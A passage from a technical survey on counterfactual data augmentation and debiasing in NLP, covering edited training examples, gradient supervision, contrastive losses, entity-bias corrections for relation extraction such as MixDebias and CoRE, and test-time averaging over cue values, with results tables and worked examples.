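The early optimism holds up better for sentiment than for inference. When Kaushik and colleagues repeated their equal-size comparison on test sets balanced between favourable and unfavourable texts, the revisions still raised BERT's accuracy, by 3.3 points on Amazon reviews, 2.3 on Yelp reviews and 10.2 on Twitter posts. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) also found gains on data from other sources, but mixed results on data from the same source. Sentiment probably benefits more because a review usually expresses its verdict in several places, so the editor has to change several robust features at once, while changing one word can be enough in an inference pair.

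The price of an edit matters too. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They paid workers to reverse a question's answer by adding or removing up to four terms. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs *r*, then *C* groups, each with one original and *c* − 1 edits, cost

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*.

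If an edit costs a third as much as a new question (*r* = 1/3), a budget of 1,500 units buys 750 groups of one question and three edits, or 3,000 questions in total, instead of 1,500 unrelated ones. Training RoBERTa on the groups raised its accuracy by about 10% on questions that experts had edited and 5% on questions from another dataset, compared with training on the unrelated questions. The advantage was still noticeable at *r* = 0.6. At *r* = 1, where the budget buys the same number of questions either way, edits were about as good as new questions on two of the three test sets.

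Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed a new one would cost $0.60, since they didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost. Edits aren't always cheap, and the 2019 edits to inference examples and reviews cost $0.65 each. The workers who edited BoolQ questions also kept revising each one until a trained model's answer was uncertain, which may have made their edits more useful than ordinary ones.

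Edited examples work better when added to ordinary data than when they replace it. RoBERTa trained on BoolQ scored 86.1% on BoolQ's test questions and 68.7% on edited ones. Training on the edited collection alone gave 78.6% on the test questions and 78.4% on the edited ones, and training on both gave 85.5% and 81.1%.

### Edits written by language models

Most of these experiments used human-written edits and small models. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to fine-tuning large language models on counterfactual data. The newer results on machine-written edits are mixed and depend heavily on the quality of the edits.

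Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three language models edit texts in six languages and added the results to the training data of a multilingual BERT model. This gave 18 combinations of language and editing model for each task. On XNLI, a translated version of MNLI, accuracy rose in 14 combinations and fell in four, three of them in Swahili. On SIB200, a dataset for classifying sentences by topic, accuracy rose in eight and fell in nine.

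The SIB200 edits flipped the classifier's prediction 73% to 92% of the time, compared with 34% to 51% for the XNLI edits. But they often didn't change the correct topic, so the new labels were wrong. Some generators returned the text unchanged, which happened for 6.7% of the SIB200 edits on average. They also often inserted a "not" where the new label required a larger change.

In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) compared edit generators of different quality. They fine-tuned Gemma3-12B to classify sentences in seven languages, using SIB200 and TAXI1500, a set of Bible verses sorted by theme. One generator was Gemma3-12B prompted to find and replace the important words. MACRO trains that generator on pairs of its own edits to prefer those that change its prediction with little rewriting. Another version learned only from the preferred edits. The table gives average accuracy in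 percent.

| Added to the training data | SIB200 | TAXI1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| Edits from a prompt alone | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| Edits from a generator trained on preferred edits | 93.0 | 76.6 |
| MACRO edits | 93.1 | 77.2 |

The weakest generator's edits lowered accuracy on both datasets, by 0.7 and 1.7 points, and didn't improve it in any of the seven languages on TAXI1500. MACRO's gains are too small to be strong evidence that it helps. The scores are consistent with test sets of 204 and 111 sentences per language. If those sizes are right, MACRO added nine correct answers out of 1,428 on SIB200 and three out of 777 on TAXI1500. On TAXI1500, MACRO lowered accuracy in four languages and raised it in three.

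These scores come from ordinary test sentences, where fine-tuning had already brought most of the available improvement, so they don't show whether the edits made the model more robust. In the experiment by Rafiuddin and colleagues on sentiment about one target, two cruder ways of generating edits slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences.

### What more varied edits can fix

Training on more kinds of edits directly addresses a model's neglect of features that the edits leave unchanged. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one kind of edit at a time, starting with insertions. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more kinds.

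Collecting more edits from the same workers doesn't necessarily add variety. On MNLI, training on edited data beat training on ordinary SNLI pairs only below about 2,000 examples, after which the benefit of more edits levelled off. For BoolQ, more edits lowered the score on questions from another dataset. Stronger models may also have less to gain. Training on SNLI edits instead of ordinary pairs raised BERT's MNLI score from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

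Varied edits can't make up for wrong labels, and removing a correlation from the training data isn't always enough to make a model robust. In one experiment, RoBERTa learned from MNLI pairs with high word overlap, selected so that all three labels were equally common. Overlap therefore couldn't predict the label, but the model still did worse on pairs with low overlap. Those pairs depend on other features, such as synonyms, that high-overlap pairs seldom contain. A model can ignore an irrelevant cue like extra punctuation once the correlation is gone, but it needs examples of what to do when a relevant cue is absent.

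The edits also have to vary within each label. For the premise "I love dogs", He lists "I don't love dogs" as a contradiction, "You don't love dogs" as neutral and "I don't fear dogs" as an entailment. These examples show a model that "don't" can appear with any label. If "don't" nearly always produced a contradiction, even a collection with many kinds of edit would strengthen the model's association between negation and contradiction.

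## Training penalties and corrections at prediction time

Researchers usually add edited texts to the training data as ordinary examples. The training program shuffles all the examples into small batches, so a review and its reversed version seldom appear together. The model learns that one text is unfavourable and another favourable, but its training error doesn't take into account that the two differ in only a few words. That difference is the most useful information in the pair because it shows which change in the text changes the label.

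Putting an original example and its edits in the same training batch does little by itself. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four small models on the edited reviews and inference pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, either shuffled or grouped this way. On data from other sources, grouping raised average accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but six of those gains were less than a point. The seventh, 2.1 points for RoBERTa on inference, came mostly from a single test of negation. The usual training error is a sum over separate examples, so comparing an original with its edit requires an additional penalty.

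### Pointing the gradient along the edit

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, proposed a penalty of this kind. A neural network represents a text as a list of numbers, *x*. The gradient *g* of its output is the direction in which a small change to *x* raises the output fastest. If *x*ᵢ represents the original and *x*ⱼ its edit, then *d* = *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ is the direction of the edit. The penalty, called gradient supervision, is

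*L*_GS = 1 − (*g* · *d*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*d*‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the penalty is 0 if they match, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Training minimises the ordinary error plus λ*L*_GS, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two numbers represent a film review, one for the reviewer's opinion and one for the genre. The original review is (−1, 1) and its favourable edited version is (1, 1), so the direction of the edit is (2, 0). A linear classifier with weights 2 and 1 scores the original −1 and the edited version 3. It labels both correctly, although it uses the genre. Its gradient is (2, 1), and the penalty is 0.11. The penalty is zero only if the classifier gives the genre no weight.

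Teney and colleagues tested the method on simple models trained with the same edited reviews and inference pairs. As a control, they applied the penalty to random pairs of examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | IMDb originals | IMDb edits | Yelp | SNLI edits | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6 | 55.3 | 82.8 | 59.0 | 46.0 |
| Originals and edits | 82.0 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 57.8 | 42.4 |
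| The same, with gradient supervision | 83.8 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 61.2 | 46.8 |
| The same, with random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 45.7 |

For reviews, random pairs ruined the classifier, so the gain depends on the real pairs. The inference results are less clear. On MNLI, adding the penalty to training with edits raised the score by 4.4 points, but using random pairs raised it by 3.3, so most of that gain may not come from the edits. The models were also weak, scoring on MNLI not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

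Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger models. Gradient supervision raised average accuracy on outside data in five of eight cases and lowered it in three, relative to ordinary training on shuffled edits. The changes ranged from a gain of 1.5 points for BERT on inference to a loss of 1.9 points for T5 on reviews.

The penalty also pushes the weights of useful features towards zero if the editor left those features unchanged, the same weakness that Joshi and He found in ordinary training on edits.

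PairCFR tries to avoid this with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. For a text *i* and another text *p* with the same label, the loss is

−log [exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ))],

where *s* is the cosine similarity of two representations, τ is a scaling constant, and the sum runs over all texts in the batch with a different label. The edited version of *i* is one of them. It shares nearly all its words with *i*, so the model has to use the edited words to separate the two. The other texts differ in many ways, which encourages the model to use the rest of the text as well.

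Adding this loss to paired training raised BERT's average accuracy on outside data from 86.6% to 87.7% for sentiment and from 53.5% to 55.6% for inference. Part of the benefit doesn't require edits. On outside sentiment data, RoBERTa scored 87.1% after ordinary training on unedited reviews, 89.3% with a contrastive loss and back-translated examples, and 89.9% with PairCFR.

### Keeping predictions alike when names change

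Changing an entity's name should not change the relation label, so relation classifiers need a penalty with the opposite purpose. MixDebias, which He and colleagues published in January 2025 with their debiased test DREB, combines such a penalty with a new way of weighting the training examples.

During training, the program replaces the entities in a sentence with others of the same type from the training set. The extractor processes both versions. If *P* stands for its probabilities for the relations in the original sentence and *Q* for those after the replacement, the penalty is

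*L*_RDA = ½ [KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *P*)].

The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If changing a name lowers the probability of "founded" from 0.9 to 0.6, and "no relation" has the remaining probability in both cases, the penalty is 0.27.

The weighting reduces the influence of sentences that the extractor gets right because of the names. Let *P*ⱼ be the probability of the correct relation *j* given the full sentence, and *C*ⱼ its probability given only the context, without the names. The estimated bias is *B*ⱼ = *P*ⱼ − λ*C*ⱼ, and the whole loss is

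*L* = −(1 − *B*ⱼ) log *P*ⱼ + β*L*_RDA.

The best value of λ was 0.2. Suppose the extractor gives the correct relation a probability of 0.9 in each of two sentences, while the context alone gives it 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The estimated biases are then 0.72 and 0.84, and the weights are 0.28 and 0.16. The first sentence counts more in training because its words state the relation.

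MixDebias raised LUKE's F1 score on TACRED's version of DREB from 44.40% to 62.44%, but slightly lowered LUKE's score on the original test, from 70.82% to 69.93%. It raised IRE's score from 50.94% to 70.02% on DREB and from 71.27% to 71.99% on the original test. Two older methods that also give less weight to examples a model can predict from the names alone raised LUKE's DREB score by only three to four points and lowered its score on the original test by six to eight.

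Nearly all the improvement comes from the penalty on changed predictions. LUKE still scored 62.06% on DREB without the bias term, but 45.77% without the penalty. IRE scored slightly higher without the bias term.

The replacement names came from the training set and DREB's names from Wikidata, so LUKE is unlikely to have merely memorised the test's names. However, MixDebias trains on almost the same kind of edit that DREB uses for testing, so the scores show only that an extractor can learn to tolerate new names of the same type. The penalty also assumes that every replacement preserves the relation, so it would push the extractor to keep answering "alternate names" even after unrelated names had replaced Ruben and Ruben van Assouw.

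### Limiting how much a name can reveal

Mensah and colleagues (2025) make each name less precise instead of replacing it. Their variational method adds random noise to the numbers that represent a name before the main network processes them. If *x* is the representation of a name, small networks compute an average μ and a spread σ from it, and the program draws

*z* = μ + σε,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The network then receives

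*x*′ = (1 − β)*x* + β*z*

for the name and the unchanged representations for all other words. With β = 0.5, the value the researchers chose, half of the original representation still gets through.

A penalty limits what *z* can reveal. It measures how far the distribution of *z* is from a standard normal distribution, and for each number in the representation it equals

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If the penalty were zero for every name, μ would always be 0 and σ always 1, so *z* would be pure noise. But some information about the name helps the extractor find the relation, which lowers the ordinary error, so training balances that error against the penalty.

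On TACRED with replaced names, the method raised LUKE's F1 score from 63.8% to 66.5% and RoBERTa's from 61.5% to 67.2%. Scores with the original names barely fell. An earlier method, which perturbs each name's representation using those of similar entities, did about as well with RoBERTa (67.5%) but less well with LUKE (64.8%).

Some of the benefit may come simply from adding noise during training, which often reduces overfitting. On the biomedical dataset, RoBERTa's score rose by 4.6 points with replaced names and by 5.3 points with the original ones. The gap between the two scores therefore didn't shrink, although it should have if the method mainly reduced entity bias.

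Mensah and colleagues also interpret a small σ² as a sign that the model relies on the name and a large one as a sign that it relies on the context. On financial texts, replacing the names raised the share of sentences in LUKE's lowest range of σ² from 4.6% to 13.2%. By this interpretation, LUKE relied more on names after the replacement, the opposite of what the method is meant to achieve. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't easily extend to large language models.

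### Subtracting the prediction from the names

A correction at prediction time leaves the trained model as it is and adjusts its output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed one, called CoRE, in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* It runs the extractor on the full sentence, on the two names with every other word masked, and on an input with everything masked. The corrected scores are

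*Y*_final = *Y*_sentence − λ₁*Y*_names − λ₂*Y*_empty,

where each *Y* is a list with one score per relation. The names-only scores estimate the entity bias, and the scores for the empty input show which relations the model favours whatever the text. The program tries values of λ₁ and λ₂ from −2 to 2 and keeps the pair with the best F1 score on a labelled validation set. If types are available, it also rules out relations that don't fit the types of the two entities.

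One TACRED sentence says that a woman called Bibi quarrelled with other farmhands and refused their demands that she convert to Islam. The IRE extractor labelled the relation between "Bibi" and "Islam" as "religion", the same answer it gave from the two names alone. CoRE changed the answer to "no relation", which is correct. With invented scores and weights of λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 0.2, the calculation could look like this:

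| Relation | Full sentence | Names only | Empty input | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| religion | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.0 = 2.0 |
| no relation | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.2 |

If the sentence had said that Bibi was a Muslim, the first score for "religion" would probably have been much higher, and the answer would have stayed the same after the subtraction.

CoRE's results depend heavily on the test. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the sentences from ENTRE, their search for misleading names, LUKE's F1 score rose from 45.0% to 61.7% and IRE's from 49.3% to 64.2%. On DREB, He and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.5 points for LUKE and 4.1 for IRE. This is probably because subtraction corrects the error caused by names that suggest a wrong relation, which ENTRE selects for, while DREB's names are chosen to suggest as little as possible about the relation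 and so leave less to subtract.

Entity types may explain part of the gain on ENTRE too. LUKE scored 61.2% there when it received each entity's type along with its name, almost the same as with CoRE. IRE already receives the types, so its 15-point improvement is better evidence that the subtraction helps.

A third test favours CoRE by design. Wang and colleagues kept only the test sentences for which the names-only prediction is wrong, so lowering that prediction's score can only help. On these sentences, CoRE raised LUKE's F1 score, averaged over the relations, from 51.9% to 69.3%. The results on the full TACRED test are more informative about ordinary use, and the effect there is small. LUKE's score rose from 72.7% to 74.6% in one set of experiments and fell from 70.8% to 70.0% in those by He and colleagues.

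### Averaging over the values of a cue

If a cue has a few known values, a program can give the text each value in turn and average the model's answers. Matton and colleagues developed this idea in October 2026 as counterfactual test-time augmentation. Let *M*(*x*) be the model's probability for one of two labels and *e*ₛ(*x*) the text after an edit that sets the cue to the value *s*. The prediction is

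*f*(*x*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ(*x*) *M*(*e*ₛ(*x*)),

with weights *w*ₛ that add up to 1. For a biography in which gender is the cue, the program makes a male and a female version and queries the model on both. The original gender then has no effect on the average, provided that the edits change nothing else and the weights don't depend on it.

The best weight for a value is the probability that a training text with the same deciding content had that value. In the earlier example, men make up 70% of the surgeons in the training data and 30% of everyone else. The table shows two biographies. The job description alone makes "surgeon" 50% likely in one and 90% likely in the other.

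| | Description supports 50% | Description supports 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer for the male version | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| Model's answer for the female version | 30.0% | 79.4% |
| Average with equal weights | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Best weights, male and female | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.66 and 0.34 |
| Average with the best weights | 50.0% | 90.0% |

Equal weights make the second probability slightly too low but keep the two biographies in the right order. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights preserve the best possible ranking, although the probabilities may be inaccurate.

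The best weights depend on the training data, which users of a model seldom have. The researchers estimate them from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text as a piece of writing:

*w*ₛ = *p*(*e*ₛ(*x*)) / Σₜ *p*(*e*ₜ(*x*)),

where *t* runs over all values of the cue. This works if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the edited versions are equally natural apart from the cue. Three checks on a batch of unlabelled texts look for signs that the estimate is unnecessary or unreliable:

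- **Strength of the cue.** If changing the cue moves the log-odds of the label by less than 0.5 on average, the choice of weights hardly matters.
- **Collapse.** If a typical text has more than 0.8 of its weight on the same value, the model may simply find one kind of edit more fluent.
- **Agreement.** The weight on the value that favours a label should rise as the rest of the text fits that label better, as the male weight does in the table. The rank correlation between the two has to be at least 0.5.

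If any check fails, the program uses equal weights. The researchers fixed the thresholds before running the checks on their experiments.

The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the cue was a closing sentence in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect or was unsure. In the other, the model distinguished attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the cue was gender. The researchers trained the models on data with a strong link between cue and label, then reversed the link in the test. They trained one set of models to predict all the words of each example and another to predict only the label.

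The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed.

| Prediction | Mathematics, all words | Biographies, all words | Mathematics, label only | Biographies, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
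| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Weights chosen by the checks | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Model trained without the link | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Estimated weights did worse after training on the label alone, probably because that training didn't teach the models how often each kind of text occurs. The checks showed this, so equal weights were used instead. Without training on the tasks, averaging with equal weights raised the score from 0.113 to 0.609 for mathematics, but only from 0.762 to 0.792 for biographies.

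Removing the cue and querying the model once ranked the examples almost as well as averaging. For mathematics, this method scored 0.659 after training on all words and 0.662 after training on the label only. For biographies, the corresponding scores were 0.919 and 0.942. Its probabilities were less accurate than those from averaging with equal weights for mathematics, but more accurate for biographies. The main advantage of averaging is that it also works when a text has no neutral version.

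The biography results may benefit from an unusually easy editing task. To reverse the link between gender and occupation, the researchers had to change the gender in at least 456 of the 582 test biographies. Claude Opus made both those changes and the edits used for averaging, so many of the averaging edits only restored a person's original gender.

Ignoring a cue also lowers scores when the cue still helps. When the link in the test data was the same as in training, the correction lowered the scores of the models trained on all words from 0.961 to 0.725 for mathematics and from 0.988 to 0.921 for biographies.

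### What each method requires

The choice among these methods depends largely on what a user has access to.

| Method | Data | Access to the model | What must be known | Cost at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient supervision | labelled originals paired with label-changing edits | full, for training | which texts form a pair | none |
| MixDebias | labelled sentences | full, for training | the entities and their types | none |
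| Variational method | labelled sentences | full, for training | where the names are | a small extra network |
| CoRE | a labelled validation set | a score for each relation | where the names are | one extra query per sentence, plus one for the empty input |
| Test-time augmentation | unlabelled texts, for the checks | label probabilities, and text probabilities for estimated weights | the cue and all its values | one query per value, plus the edits |

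Gradient supervision is the only one of these methods that doesn't require anyone to identify a spurious cue, because the edits show what matters. It also takes more compute to train, because each batch needs two additional backward passes through the network. Test-time augmentation suits people who can only query a finished model, but it needs a short list of values. There is no such list for names, so a version for relation classifiers would have to average over a sample of them.

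### Ignoring names does not mean reading the relation

A penalty that encourages invariance can only discourage over-reaction. The MixDebias penalty compares "Facebook acquired Instagram" with "Google acquired Instagram", but never with "Facebook sued Instagram". A classifier that gave every sentence the same probabilities would receive zero penalty. The ordinary classification loss on labelled sentences prevents this, but it also reinforces any shortcut that works in the training data.

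One such shortcut is to report any mentioned relation that fits the entity types. A model that uses it gives the same answer after every change of name, so the penalty doesn't correct it. CoRE may not correct it either, because the false evidence comes from the words that state the relation, and the names-only input omits those words. Test-time augmentation removes only the influence of the chosen cue.

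Training for invariance can make under-reaction worse. Chen and colleagues found that training models on synonyms made them more likely to miss antonyms. This also happened on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the model must decide whether two questions ask the same thing. An ordinary BERT model classified a question about the "sameness" of analog and digital systems as a duplicate of one about their difference, with 97.6% confidence. Antonyms caused this kind of error 45% of the time in an ordinary BERT model, and training on synonyms raised the rate to 50%. The harm depends on the kind of edit. On MNLI, the researchers found no significant rise in errors when they added or removed a negation instead of substituting an antonym.

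Their remedy uses both kinds of edit in one loss. Let *x*₌ be a version of *x* with the same label, *x*≠ a version with a different label, and *d* the distance between the model's representations of two texts. The added loss is

max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*₌) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*≠)),

where *m* is a margin. The loss falls as the model moves the label-preserving edit closer to the original and the label-changing edit further away. On the Quora questions, it reduced BERT's failures on antonyms from 45% to 16% and on synonyms from 21% to 16%, while accuracy on unedited questions stayed at about 91%. Training on synonyms alone had reduced the synonym failures further, to 5%, so the balanced loss gives up some invariance in exchange for a better response to real changes.

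For relation extraction, a sentence with a renamed entity could serve as *x*₌ and a sentence with a changed relation as *x*≠. The distance alone wouldn't teach the extractor which new relation to report, so training would also need the correct label for the changed sentence.
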